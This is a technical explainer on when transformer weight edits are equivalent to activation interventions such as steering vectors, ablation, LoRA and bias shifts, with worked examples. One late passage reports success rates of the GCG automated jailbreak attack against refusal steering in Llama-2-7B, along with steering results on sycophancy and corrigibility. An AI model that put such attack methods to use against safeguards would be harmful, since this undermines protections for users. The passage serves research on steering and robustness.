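# Weight edits and activation interventions in transformers: when they are equivalent and when they differ

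## Weights, activations and what it means for two edits to be the same

A transformer is the type of neural network behind almost all current language models. It takes a text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a probability for each token that could come next. Weights are the numbers set during training, and they then stay the same for every text. Activations are the intermediate results, which the network computes again each time it runs. To change a trained model's behaviour, someone can therefore edit the weights, or leave them alone and alter the activations during a run.

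Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Why Steering Works* that researchers have mostly studied weight edits and activation interventions separately. Yet some weight edits are equivalent to activation interventions. For example, adding a vector to a layer's bias has exactly the same effect as adding it to the layer's output. Other weight edits can't be reproduced by adding a fixed vector, because changing a matrix can affect the output differently for each input. Telling these cases apart requires a description of the network and a precise definition of "the same".

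### One token through a transformer block

The model first looks up each token in an embedding matrix to get a vector of d numbers, where d is 768 in GPT-2 small and 12,288 in the largest GPT-3. That vector is the starting value of the residual stream at the token's position, and each layer then adds its output to the stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel because it does no processing itself and the layers use it to pass information to one another.

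Each layer, or block, has two components, attention and a multilayer perceptron (MLP). With h for the residual stream at one position as it enters the block, the common "pre-norm" design computes

h′ = h + Attn(norm(h))

h″ = h′ + MLP(norm(h′))

The function norm rescales a vector to a standard size. Most recent models use RMSNorm, which divides the vector by the root mean square of its entries and multiplies each entry by a learned gain. Doubling h therefore leaves norm(h) unchanged, and the effect of adding a vector to the stream depends on the stream's size.

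Attention moves information between positions through several heads that work in parallel. Let xᵢ be the normalised stream at the current position i, and xⱼ the normalised stream at a position j ≤ i. A head computes a query W_Q xᵢ and, for every j, a key W_K xⱼ and a value W_V xⱼ. It takes the dot product of the query with each key and applies a softmax, which turns these scores into positive shares Aᵢⱼ that sum to one. These shares are called the attention pattern. The head adds up the values in those proportions, multiplies the sum by an output matrix W_O, and adds the result, W_O Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ W_V xⱼ, to the stream at position i.

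The MLP processes each position separately. In its plain form it computes W_down φ(W_up x), where φ is a nonlinear function such as ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero. *Through the Looking Glass* (Oskin, 2026) splits this computation into units, with 3,072 per layer in a model of GPT-2 small's design. Each unit uses one row w of W_up and one column c of W_down, and contributes φ(w·x) c, a fixed direction scaled by a number that depends on the input. Llama, Gemma and Qwen models use a gated form, which *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (Adila, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) writes as W_down(φ(W_gate x) ⊙ W_up x), where ⊙ is entry-by-entry multiplication.

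After the last block, the model normalises the stream h again and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix W_U, which gives one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. A softmax then turns the logits into probabilities. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) writes the whole readout as softmax(W_U norm(h)).

Every matrix that touches the residual stream either writes to it or reads from it. A writer is a matrix or bias whose output the model adds to the stream, and a reader is a matrix that takes the normalised stream as input.

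| Matrix | Role | Takes in | Output goes to |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Embedding | writer | the token | residual stream |
| Query, key, value | readers | normalised stream | the attention head |
| Attention output projection | writer | the head's mixture of values | residual stream |
| MLP gate and up-projection | readers | normalised stream | the MLP's units |
| MLP down-projection | writer | the units' activations | residual stream |
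| Unembedding | reader | normalised final stream | logits |

Editing a matrix that writes to the residual stream changes the stream directly, but the effect of editing a matrix inside a block that reads from the stream reaches it only after passing through a softmax, a nonlinear function or at least one more matrix.

Not every model fits this picture. Raschka, in *The Big LLM Architecture Comparison*, notes that OLMo 2 normalises the output of each component instead of its input, and that Gemma 3 does both. In such models, the component's output passes through a norm before it is added to the stream, so adding a constant to that output no longer changes the stream by a constant. The Pythia models run attention and MLP in parallel on the same h. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) departs further by using "hyper-connections", which widen the stream from one vector to several and mix these vectors between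 layers with matrices that the model partly computes from the input. Peng, Rai and colleagues (2026) observe in *Ablate and Rescue* that most interpretability methods assume a single stream and do not carry over directly to models with several.

### Changing weights and changing activations

A weight edit is a permanent change to a weight matrix or bias, ΔW or Δb, that is the same for every input. Oskin added an association the model had not held before by overwriting one spare MLP unit with a row that responds to a cue and a column that promotes a target token. The target rose from rank 578 to rank 1 among the model's predictions, and the loss on held-out text increased by a quarter of one percent.

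An activation intervention changes an internal vector during the forward pass (the computation that leads from text to probabilities) without changing the weights. The method in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* runs a model on the prompts "Love" and "Hate", subtracts one set of activations from the other at a chosen layer, scales the difference and adds it to the residual stream while the model processes another prompt. Given "I hate you because", the unmodified model continued with an insult, while the steered model continued with "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever".

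The vector in that example is a steering vector, the vector v that a constant shift h → h + v adds to steer behaviour. The shift adds the same v for every input. *From Directions to Cones* (Yu, Bulusu and colleagues, 2025) adds its vector at all token positions, while the Love-minus-Hate method adds its vector at only some of them. This difference matters when comparing a shift with a bias, because a bias acts at every position. *Steering by Influence* (2026) uses "steering" more broadly, to include removing a direction.

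Directional ablation removes the component of an activation h along a chosen unit direction r, using the formula h → h − (r·h) r. The formula is fixed, but the amount it subtracts varies with the input, so the edit is not a constant shift. When Yu and colleagues ablated a direction for the truth of simple statements in five Qwen and Gemma models, at least 98.6% of the correct answers became wrong. Ablating a direction at one layer is usually not enough, because later layers can write the component back. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) therefore projects the same direction out at all 80 layers of its model.

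A fixed activation patch replaces an activation with the same stored vector for every input. It therefore erases all differences between inputs at the place where it acts, whereas a constant shift preserves them. Peng and colleagues applied a fixed patch when they set two streams of a multi-stream model to zero. They then restored one stream from a saved run on the same text, which is not a fixed patch because the saved vector differs from text to text.

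The usual way to edit weights is fine-tuning, which continues training on new data and changes all the weights or a chosen subset. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) introduced low-rank adaptation, a variant that trains fewer parameters. It freezes a weight matrix W₀ and learns the change as a product of two thin matrices, ΔW = BA, where B has r columns, A has r rows and r is far smaller than either dimension of W₀. B starts at zero, so training begins from the unmodified model. In GPT-3, a rank of one or two could be enough.

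A LoRA update can also be applied as either kind of change. During training, BA runs as a side branch, and the model adds BAx to the frozen layer's output W₀x, which amounts to an activation intervention. For deployment, an engineer can make a weight edit instead by storing the sum W₀ + BA and dropping the branch. The two compute the same thing because (W₀ + BA)x = W₀x + BAx. Reversibility does not distinguish weight edits from activation interventions, because anyone who kept ΔW can subtract it. Hu and colleagues propose doing this to switch between tasks. *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) counts reversibility as an advantage of steering and calls fine-tuning hard to reverse, which is true for someone who has only the final weights.

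Xu and colleagues describe all these changes with one formula, in which an edit changes a layer's output by ΔW x + Δb. A steering vector is the case where ΔW is zero. Sharing a formula doesn't make the cases interchangeable, because ΔW x generally varies with x and Δb does not. Whether ΔW x is constant for a particular ΔW depends on which inputs reach the layer.

### Four senses of "the same"

A weight edit and an activation intervention on the same model can have the same result in at least four senses.

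- *Layer equality*: the modified layer gives the same output for every input vector.
- *Network equality*: the whole model gives the same probabilities for every text.
- *Equality on a dataset*: the outputs agree on the inputs that occur in some dataset, and may differ on any other.
- *First-order equality*: for changes of a small size ε, the outputs differ only by terms of order ε², so halving the change cuts the discrepancy to about a quarter.

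If two edits make a layer compute the same function and the rest of the model is identical, the two edited networks also compute the same function, so they agree on any dataset. But two networks can agree on one dataset and differ on other inputs, and they can compute the same function even when their edited layers don't.

A toy model shows this. Its residual stream is two numbers wide, its vocabulary has two tokens, and its last step computes the logits W_U x from the normalised stream x. The first person makes the weight edit ΔW = v aᵀ with a = (1, 0), which adds to the logits the vector v times the first entry of x. The second leaves W_U alone and adds v itself on every input. Let v be (1, 0), so that both changes act on the first token's logit, and let the dataset give rise only to x = (1, 1) and x = (1, −1). The first entry is 1 both times, and the two models agree on the entire dataset.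 Now a new text produces x = (−1, 1). The weight edit lowers the first logit by 1 while the constant shift still raises it by 1, and the odds on the first token differ between the models by a factor of e², about 7.4. (Had the first entry been 1 on every possible input, the two changes would have been one operation. Elhage and colleagues use this trick to fold biases into weight matrices.)

With v = (1, 1), the logits at x = (−1, 1) differ again, because one change lowers both logits and the other raises both. But softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so the two changes give the same probabilities on every input, and network equality holds even though layer equality fails.

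An MLP unit that squares its input z shows how two edits can be equal to first order. Adding ε to the input gives z² + 2zε + ε², while adding 2zε to the output gives the same result without the ε² term. At z = 3, the two results are 9.61 and 9.6 when ε = 0.1, and 25 and 21 when ε = 2. Adila and colleagues compare fine-tuning with steering to first order, and also show that the two differ in the functions they can express.

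Real transformers have the same gaps. *The Empirical Impact of Neural Parameter Symmetries, or Lack Thereof* (2024) uses the term "parameter space symmetry" for a change of parameters that leaves the network's function the same on all inputs. *ARO* (2026) describes one that runs through the whole model, in which every writer is multiplied by a rotation R and every reader by its inverse. RMSNorm commutes with rotations once the readers have absorbed its gains, so the model computes the same function even though every vector in its residual stream is rotated by R. A steering vector v for the old model has to become Rv in the new one. *Interfaces and Modules* (2026) lists a smaller case, in which one vector is added to all the keys of an attention head. This shifts all the scores for a given query by the same amount, and the softmax cancels the shift, unless the model afterwards rotates the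 keys by position, as many now do. The same paper also gives an example of agreement on a limited set of inputs. If a ReLU unit is never active on those inputs, its outgoing weights can take any value without affecting the model's outputs on them.

Experiments can test only equality on a dataset, and they often test something weaker, such as equal accuracy. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) warns that equal accuracy can hide different solutions. It cites a finding that explaining 90% of the variance in full fine-tuning's weight change takes 10 to 100 times the rank of a typical LoRA adapter. Adila and colleagues report that steering comes within 0.2% to 0.9% of full fine-tuning's average accuracy, but the steered and fine-tuned models may still answer differently, even on the test questions.

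### Why the difference matters for interpretability

Interpretability researchers study a network's weights and activations to work out what it computes. Much of this work relies on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a network represents concepts as directions in its activation space. Ostermann and colleagues need only a weak version, in which this holds approximately and often enough for interventions to work.

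If a weight change adds a constant shift, one direction describes it completely at the layer where it acts. A researcher can compare that direction with known steering vectors, or multiply it by the unembedding to see which tokens it promotes. If the shift varies with the input, a single direction describes the change only partly. In the toy model, the weight edit adds a multiple of v whose sign and size depend on a. Someone who looked only at v would wrongly conclude that the edit always favours the first token. The problem is worse when an edit acts only on a rare trigger, because its average effect over ordinary text may be close to zero.

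Oskin's measurements on single MLP units give an idea of how much information the weights alone can leave out. What a unit writes, judged by the predictions it drives, depends about equally on its weights and on when it fires. Its output column alone only narrows what it writes to a seventh of the vocabulary.

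## Which weight edits are constant shifts or fixed rules on activations

A linear layer with weight matrix W and bias b turns an input x into Wx + b. If someone changes the matrix by ΔW and the bias by Δb, the new output is

(W + ΔW)x + (b + Δb) = (Wx + b) + ΔWx + Δb

On the right, Wx + b is the old output and the rest is a shift, δ(x) = ΔWx + Δb. Every weight edit therefore has the same effect as an activation intervention that adds δ(x) to the layer's output. This is exact, however large the edit. (When someone edits several layers at once, x has to be the input that reaches the layer in the edited model, because the earlier edits have already changed it.)

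Xu and colleagues count the adjustable numbers that determine this shift. GPT-2 small's MLP down-projection turns 3,072 numbers into 768, and by their count a full edit of it has 2,360,064 adjustable numbers, a rank-one LoRA update has 3,840, and a steering vector has 768.

A weight edit changes the layer's output by δ(x), where x is the layer's input. Someone who intervenes at the output can't always compute δ(x) from the old output. For some edits, δ(x) is constant. For others, it varies with x, but a fixed linear formula can compute it from the old output. For the rest, δ(x) depends on information about x that the old output no longer contains.

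### Edits that add a constant

An edit to a linear layer shifts its output by the same amount on every possible input only if it changes the bias alone. The shift is ΔWx + Δb, which equals Δb at x = 0. If the shift is the same for every x, then ΔWx = 0 for every x, so ΔW is zero.

The requirement is weaker if the shift only has to be constant on a dataset. Two inputs x and x′ get the same shift when ΔW(x − x′) = 0, so ΔW must send every difference between inputs in the dataset to zero. In the toy model, the inputs (1, 1) and (1, −1) differ by (0, 2), which the edit sent to zero because it did not depend on the second entry. The differences among n inputs span at most n − 1 dimensions, so for any 768 inputs to a layer that takes in 768 numbers, at least one non-zero ΔW gives them all the same shift. But every token position supplies an input, so a few pages of text supply more than 768. Once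 the differences span all 768 dimensions, the shift is constant only if ΔW is zero.

GPT-2 is an exception because some nonzero weight edits add the same vector on every input. Its LayerNorm subtracts the mean of a vector's entries, rescales them, then multiplies entry i by a learned gain γᵢ and adds a learned bias βᵢ. Before the gains are applied, the entries sum to zero. If a is the vector with entries 1/γᵢ, then a·x equals the sum of all βᵢ/γᵢ for every LayerNorm output x, whatever the text. Adding ΔW = u aᵀ to a matrix that takes x as input therefore adds the same multiple of u every time. RMSNorm doesn't subtract the mean, so models that use it lack this exception.

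### Edits that a linear rule on the output can reproduce

If ΔW = NW for some square matrix N, the shift is NWx + Δb. This equals N(y − b) + Δb, where y = Wx + b is the old output, so the shift depends on x only through y. With N = 0.1 I, where I is the identity matrix, the edit makes Wx 10% larger. With N = −I and Δb = p − b, it replaces the output with p on every input, which is a fixed activation patch. With N = −rrᵀ, it removes the component of Wx along the unit vector r.

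Such an N exists exactly when every x with Wx = 0 also has ΔWx = 0. The vectors with Wx = 0 make up the null space of W, and adding one of them to an input leaves the layer's output unchanged. If ΔW = NW and Wx = 0, then ΔWx = NWx = 0. Conversely, suppose ΔW sends every vector in the null space of W to zero, and let N send each Wx to ΔWx. Two inputs with the same output differ by a vector in that null space, so they need the same shift and N is well defined. One such matrix is N = ΔW W⁺, where W⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of W, the usual substitute when a matrix has no inverse. *Informativity of Data-Knowledge Pairs for Lyapunov Equations* (2026) uses this standard fact of linear algebra in the same form, where a matrix M vanishes on the null space of C exactly when M = HC for some H.

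If any rule on the output, even a nonlinear one, reproduces a weight edit for every input vector, then a linear rule (plus a constant) does too. When Wx = 0, the inputs x and 0 give the same output, so a rule that depends only on the output adds the same vector to both. To match the rule, the edit must therefore have ΔWx = 0 whenever Wx = 0, which is enough for a linear rule to exist.

Whether a matrix's edits meet the condition depends mostly on its shape. The table gives the shapes in GPT-2 small.

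| Matrix | Outputs × inputs | Null space | Is every edit a linear rule on the output? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MLP up-projection | 3,072 × 768 | only 0, at full column rank | yes |
| MLP down-projection | 768 × 3,072 | at least 2,304 dimensions | no |
| Attention output projection, all heads together | 768 × 768 | only 0, if invertible | yes |
| Query, key or value matrix of one head | 64 × 768 | at least 704 dimensions | no |
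| Unembedding | 50,257 × 768 | only 0, at full column rank | yes |

For an edit ΔW to the down-projection to have the form NW, it must be zero on at least 2,304 of the 3,072 input dimensions. N has 589,824 entries and ΔW has 2,359,296, so edits of this form cover at most a quarter of the dimensions of the space of possible edits. Fine-tuning does not restrict ΔW to this form. Gradient descent changes W by a sum of terms g xᵀ, where g is the gradient at the output and x is the input. The rows of each term are multiples of xᵀ, which need not lie in the span of W's rows.

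The up-projection W maps a narrow input x to a wider output. If W has full column rank, meaning that Wx = 0 only when x = 0, the output determines the input, so every edit ΔW is equivalent to a linear rule on the output with N = ΔW W⁺. This rule has to act before the MLP's nonlinear function, because ReLU discards information about x. N can also be very large. If W shrinks some input direction to a thousandth of its length, N may have to magnify it a thousandfold, along with any rounding error.

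### Edits that depend on what the output has lost

A rule that depends only on the activation can fail to reproduce a weight edit, even in a layer with two inputs and one output. Let W = [1 1], so the layer adds its inputs, and let the edit be ΔW = [1 0], which adds the first input again. The inputs (1, −1) and (0, 0) both give the activation 0 before the edit, but the edit adds 1 for (1, −1) and 0 for (0, 0). The rule must add the same amount in both cases, so it can't match the edit on both inputs.

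A linear rule can still approximate the edit's effect. If the two entries of x are uncorrelated, with mean 0 and variance 1, the best linear rule adds half the activation. Its mean squared error is 0.5, compared with 1 for adding nothing.

A linear rule on activations can also fail when two inputs have nearly the same activation but the weight edit adds different amounts to them. On (0, 0) the activation is 0 and the edit adds 0. On (1, −0.99) the activation is 0.01 and the edit adds 1. To match both, the rule has to add 100 times the activation. On (1, 1), where the activation is 2, it then adds 200, while the weight edit adds 1.

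Exact collisions are easy to construct with arbitrary vectors, but they may never occur between real prompts. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove that different prompts give different final states at the last token with probability one. The proof covers transformers with smooth activation functions, random starting weights and any finite number of gradient descent steps. They also found no collisions in billions of comparisons on six language models. In principle, a complicated enough rule could therefore identify the prompt from the residual stream and add whatever the weight edit would have added. But this rule would amount to a lookup table, and the theorem doesn't show that a simple rule would work. The theorem also applies to the state of the residual stream, not to the output of a single down-projection.

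Experiments with adapters, small trainable networks added to a frozen model, suggest that access to the input helps in practice. *Towards a Unified View of Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning* (He, Ma and colleagues, 2021) compared sequential adapters, which compute their change from a component's output, with parallel adapters, which compute it from the component's input as LoRA does. With equal numbers of parameters, parallel adapters on the MLP scored 20.66 on a summarisation measure (ROUGE-2) and 36.4 on a translation measure (BLEU), while sequential adapters scored 19.98 and 35.6. Parallel adapters on attention also scored higher in both tasks. These results fit the null-space argument, but the gaps are modest, and adapters aren't edits to an existing matrix because they contain a ReLU.

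A rule can also recover lost information by acting at a different place. Adila and colleagues find that steering after the whole block can express changes that steering at the MLP's output can't. An extreme case shows why this is plausible. If the down-projection were all zeros, the MLP's output would be the same for every text, so a rule acting there could only add a constant. The residual stream after the block would still contain everything that entered the MLP, so a rule acting there could vary with the text.

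### How close an edit comes to a constant

Few edits of a weight matrix are exactly constant on real text, but some are nearly constant. To measure this, let the layer's inputs have mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, and let c be a constant vector that someone adds in place of δ(x). The discrepancy is

δ(x) − c = ΔW(x − μ) + (ΔWμ + Δb − c)

The term ΔW(x − μ) averages to zero, so the mean squared length of the discrepancy is the sum of the two terms' mean squared lengths. The choice of c affects only the term in brackets, and c = ΔWμ + Δb makes it vanish. The best constant is therefore the average shift, and the mean squared error that remains is

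E‖ΔW(x − μ)‖² = tr(ΔW Σ ΔWᵀ)

where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The share of the edit that a constant accounts for is then

constant share = ‖ΔWμ + Δb‖² / (‖ΔWμ + Δb‖² + tr(ΔW Σ ΔWᵀ))

An edit's share is 100% if it causes the same non-zero shift across the dataset, and 0% if its shifts vary but average to zero.

A rank-one edit ΔW = u aᵀ with no change of bias adds the vector u to the output, scaled by the gate a·x. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025) interprets a rank-one LoRA update as an intervention vector whose strength adapts to the representation. If the gate has mean m and standard deviation s, the best constant shift is m u, the remaining mean squared error is s²‖u‖², and the constant share is m²/(m² + s²).

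If the gate has a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 1, the share is 16/17, or about 94%, and adding 4u to every output nearly reproduces the edit. If the mean is 0, the share is 0% and the best constant shift is zero. If the gate is 10 on one input in a hundred and 0 otherwise, its mean is 0.1 and its mean square is 1, so the share is 1%.

This share depends on both the edit and the dataset. Suppose the gate has a standard deviation of 1 on two datasets, with a mean of 4 on one and −4 on the other. The edit is 94% constant on each dataset but 0% constant on an equal mixture of the two. The share measures squared length rather than the effect on the model's answers, so the constant may not reproduce the edited model's behaviour if later layers respond strongly to the remaining 6%.

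### Activation rules that fold into weights

Engineers often want to go in the other direction and turn an activation rule into an ordinary set of weights, which needs no special code to run. Suppose the rule replaces an activation y with My + c, where M is a matrix and c a constant vector. Maps of this form are called affine. If the rule acts on the output of a layer, then

M(Wx + b) + c = (MW)x + (Mb + c)

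so the engineer stores MW as the new matrix and Mb + c as the new bias. If the rule acts on a layer's input instead, the new matrix is WM and the new bias is b + Wc.

Only affine rules can be folded into a linear layer this way, because the layer computes an affine function of its input whatever its weights are. Strictly, a rule after the layer has to be affine only on vectors that the layer can output, and a rule before the layer may do anything in directions that W sends to zero. Folding in the constant c requires a bias. Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, write that weights can't absorb a constant offset, but this is true only if the layer has no bias and none can be added.

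Several steering rules besides constant shifts are affine, including two discussed in *MidSteer* (Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues, 2026). Reflection, h → h − 2(s·h)s, reverses an activation's component along a unit direction s to replace a concept with its opposite. LEACE, an earlier method for erasing a concept, finds the affine map that changes the activations least, on average, among those that reduce their covariance with the concept's label to zero. A linear predictor can then learn nothing about the concept from the activations. Gaintseva and colleagues prove that removing the concept's direction is the same as LEACE when the activations have mean zero and the identity as their covariance matrix. In general, LEACE uses a different matrix and adds a constant that keeps the mean activation unchanged.

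Another common way to find a steering rule starts from a probe, a function f that someone trains to score how strongly an activation x expresses a concept. Steering along the gradient, x → x + α∇f(x), moves the activation in the direction that raises the score fastest. Zhu and Khalili (2026), in *WAQS*, work out which probes give a rule that folds. The gradient of a linear probe is the same everywhere, so the rule is a constant shift. A quadratic probe has the form

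f(x) = xᵀPx + p·x + k

where P is a symmetric matrix, p a vector and k a number. Its gradient is 2Px + p, so the steered activation is (I + 2αP)x + αp. The shift varies with x, yet the rule is affine.

Zhu and Khalili prove that x + α∇f(x), with α non-zero, is affine only if the probe f is at most quadratic. If the step is affine, the gradient is too, so f has constant second derivatives. The proof assumes that these derivatives are continuous, and it covers only full steps along the gradient. Rescaling a quadratic probe's gradient to a fixed length, or steering only when the score is low, generally makes the rule non-affine. Some affine rules don't come from any probe's gradient. For example, a 90-degree rotation in a plane can be folded into weights, but its matrix isn't symmetric, while the matrix for a quadratic probe's step, I + 2αP, always is.

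Their statistical argument explains when a constant shift should be enough. Suppose that activations with the concept follow a Gaussian distribution with mean μ₊ and covariance Σ₊, and those without it follow one with mean μ₋ and covariance Σ₋. The log-odds that the concept is present are then a quadratic function of x, with the gradient

Σ₊⁻¹(μ₊ − x) − Σ₋⁻¹(μ₋ − x)

If the covariances are equal, x cancels and the gradient is a constant vector. Otherwise, the best direction depends on the activation's current value. In one dimension, let the activations have mean 2 and variance 1 with the concept, and mean 0 and variance 4 without it. The gradient is then 2 − 0.75x. A constant shift would move every activation equally, but a step of α times this gradient moves an activation at 0 up by 2α, one at 2 up by 0.5α, and one at 4 down by α.

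When such a rule follows a linear layer, the weight edit is ΔW = 2αPW, which applies a linear rule to the output, with N = 2αP. For activations of 4,096 numbers, a full P has about 16.8 million entries, so Zhu and Khalili restrict its rank. Their smallest quadratic probe has 12,289 parameters, compared with 4,097 for a linear one.

Folding is harder when the rule acts on the residual stream. After an MLP, the rule multiplies both the MLP's output and the old stream h′ by M. An engineer can fold M into the down-projection to transform the MLP's output, but h′ arrives over the skip connection, which has no weight matrix. Zhu and Khalili say that such a rule generally has to run during inference. This limits the usefulness of folding, because steering the stream before attention gave the best score on one truthfulness measure in their comparison of seven positions, although all seven scores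 were between 26.7% and 30.0%.

The folded edit ran as fast as the unmodified model on Llama-3.1-8B. Adding a constant vector at run time reduced speed by only about 0.3%, so folding gains little for constant shifts. The potential advantage of a quadratic probe is that its shift varies with the input without slowing the model.

In the steering experiments, that advantage depended on the task. On a test of sycophancy, a quadratic probe reduced the model's preference for the sycophantic answer by 0.078 on a probability scale, while a linear probe reduced it by 0.036. On a test of corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), the reductions were nearly equal, at 0.036 and 0.032. When Llama-2-7B was steered to refuse harmful requests, the automated attack GCG succeeded 9% of the time against quadratic steering and 10% against linear steering. Spherical steering, which rotates activations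 by an amount that depends on the input, reduced this to 0%, but accuracy on school mathematics was 19.5%, compared with 22.4% under quadratic steering.

The most informative experiment used TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Zhu and Khalili steered one attention head of Llama-2-7B with a quadratic probe, then replaced the varying shift with its average over the probe's training data. Apart from the steering strength, which they tuned separately for each method, this average is the best constant from the formula above. GPT-4o judged whether the answers were true and whether they were informative.

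| Steering method | Answers judged true | Share true × share informative |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Quadratic probe, shift varies with input | 41.6% | 20.4% |
| Quadratic probe, average shift only | 38.6% | 13.5% |
| Linear probe | 38.1% | 13.3% |
| Difference in means | 39.5% | 18.8% |

Averaging the quadratic probe's shift removed nearly all of its lead over the linear probe, so the lead came from the shift's variation rather than from a better constant direction. But difference in means, which always adds the same vector, still reached 18.8% on the combined score. The constant closest to a varying shift in squared error therefore isn't necessarily the constant that steers best. On this model, quadratic steering also gave a higher prediction loss on ordinary text (2.41) than difference in means (2.17) or the linear probe (2.13).

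## Bias shifts and steering vectors

A constant shift is the easiest activation rule to fold into a transformer's weights, because it needs only a bias. Suppose an engineer adds a vector v to the bias b of an MLP's down-projection. With m for the activations of the MLP's units, the residual stream after a pre-norm block becomes

h′ + (W_down m + b + v) = (h′ + W_down m + b) + v

After the block, the residual stream in the model with the edited bias equals the stream in the original model plus a steering vector v. The bias is the same for every token, so v is added at every position of every prompt. The later layers are the same in the edited and steered models and receive the same inputs, so both models give the same probabilities on every text, however large v is. In practice, the results can differ slightly because floating-point rounding depends on the order of addition.

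Adding a fixed vector v to the MLP's output has the same effect as adding it to the stream after the skip connection, because the skip connection only adds h′. The location does matter for the input-dependent rules that Adila and colleagues mostly train. They also trained a version with single vectors instead of matrices, for which the two locations are equivalent in a pre-norm model.

Adding a steering vector before layer l is the same as adding it to the down-projection bias in layer l − 1, because each layer's output is the next layer's input. The code in *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (2025) adds a trained vector to the output of a Qwen2 layer at every position. That output includes the skip connection, so a down-projection bias equal to the vector in the same layer would compute the same function. With steering at several layers, each vector goes into the bias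 of the layer whose output it is added to.

Changing the bias of the attention output projection shifts the residual stream between attention and the MLP. The MLP in the same block then receives the shifted stream, so the effect differs from adding the same vector after the block. In the Pythia models, attention and the MLP run in parallel, so adding the vector to either one's output bias has the same effect.

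Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, used the attention bias to make a model more truthful. They add a constant vector to the output of each selected attention head, with 48 heads selected in LLaMA-7B. The output projection is linear, so shifting one head's output by u shifts the residual stream by W_O u, where W_O is that head's part of the projection. The shifts in each layer therefore sum to one constant vector, which they store as the projection's bias. They released a version of LLaMA-2-7B with this edit. In LLaMA-7B, the intervention raised the share of TruthfulQA answers judged true from 31.6% to 49.1%, but it also raised the prediction loss on ordinary web text from 2.16 to 2.48.

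Woo, Shin and Hwang (2026), in *Learn the Effects, Not the Examples*, fit a change to the same projection so that a model behaves as if its prompt contained worked examples. They run each query with and without the examples, record how the attention output changes, and fit both a matrix change ΔW and a bias change Δb. Their solution for the bias is

Δb = (mean change in output) − ΔW (mean input)

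With ΔW fixed at zero, Δb is the mean change, which is a steering vector. The input-dependent part, ΔW, reportedly accounts for most of the method's performance.

The tutorial *Implementing activation steering* instead describes folding a shift v forward, by adding Wv to the bias of the layer that takes the shifted vector as input. It warns that this generally doesn't work for the residual stream. The next block normalises h + v, and norm(h + v) is not norm(h) plus a constant. The skip connection also carries v past that block to all later blocks. Adding v to the bias of the preceding layer that writes to the residual stream avoids both problems.

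| Where someone adds the constant vector v | Weight edit with the same effect |
| --- | --- |
| Stream before the first block | add v to every row of the embedding matrix |
| Output of one attention head | add W_O v to the attention output projection's bias |
| Stream between attention and MLP | add v to the attention output projection's bias |
| Stream after a block | add v to that block's down-projection bias |
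| Normalised final stream | add W_U v to a bias on the logits |

Different steering vectors can have the same effect. GPT-2's LayerNorm subtracts the mean of a vector's entries, so adding the same number to every entry of the residual stream doesn't change the input to any later attention layer, MLP or the unembedding. Two steering vectors that differ only by a constant added to every entry therefore give the same output probabilities.

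### Shifting every embedding

A shift v just before the first block has no earlier bias to go into, but an engineer can add v to every row of the embedding matrix instead. Each token looks up exactly one row, so this shifts the stream by v at every position. It works even in a model without biases. If the model multiplies its embeddings by a fixed number before the first block, the engineer divides v by that number before adding it.

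Many models use the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, an arrangement called weight tying. In these models, the edit also changes the logits directly. Let e_t be the row for token t, and let x be the normalised final stream in the steered model. The token's logit changes from e_t·x to

(e_t + v)·x = e_t·x + v·x

The extra term v·x doesn't depend on t, so every logit changes by the same amount. The softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so the edited model and the steered model have different logits but the same probabilities. The probabilities would differ in a model that passes its logits through a nonlinear function before the softmax.

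GPT-2 adds a learned vector for each position to the token's embedding, so an engineer can add v to every row of the position table instead and leave the unembedding unchanged.

### Missing biases and extra norms

Many current models have no bias where the edit needs one. Raschka explains that Llama-style models omit biases from their attention and MLP projections because these layers work well without them. Omitting them saves few parameters, since a square layer of width 4,096 has about 16.8 million weights and its bias would add only 4,096 more. Raschka notes that some recent models, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss and Z.ai's GLM-4.5, still have biases in attention.

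An engineer can usually add a missing bias, since having no bias is the same as having a bias of zero. Hugging Face's Llama configuration has separate settings for attention and MLP biases, both off by default. Each setting adds biases to several projections, so the engineer sets the unwanted ones to zero. The resulting model computes exactly the same function as the steered one, but it has parameters that the original architecture lacks. If only changes to existing weights count as weight edits, the steering vector has no exact equivalent in that architecture.

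A norm after the writer is a more serious obstacle. Raschka finds such norms in Gemma 4, Olmo 3 and Arcee AI's Trinity Large, and in the earlier Gemma and OLMo models. If y is the MLP's output, the stream receives norm(y), and adding v to the MLP's output bias changes this to norm(y + v). The resulting shift, norm(y + v) − norm(y), depends on y.

For example, a component might output two numbers, y, that pass through an RMSNorm whose gains are 1. Adding the bias v = (1, 0) to y = (1, 1) before the norm changes the norm's output from (1, 1) to about (1.26, 0.63), so the second entry falls even though v is zero there. Adding the same bias to y = (10, 10) changes the norm's output only from (1, 1) to about (1.05, 0.95). As v grows, norm(y + v) approaches norm(v) for every y, so with a very strong bias the norm's output barely depends on the input. A steering vector added after the norm has none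 of these effects.

In such a model, a constant shift belongs in a bias after the norm. LayerNorm usually has one, but RMSNorm usually doesn't, so the engineer again has to add a parameter. The norm also sits between the two places where Adila and colleagues could add a single vector. In Gemma-3-1b, one of their test models, adding the vector to the MLP's output before the norm therefore has a different effect from adding it after the block.

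### Which positions receive the vector

A bias acts on every token, including the first token and the rest of the prompt. Steering code often adds its vector only at the last token, or only to tokens after the prompt. The difference affects later text because each position uses keys and values from the positions before it.

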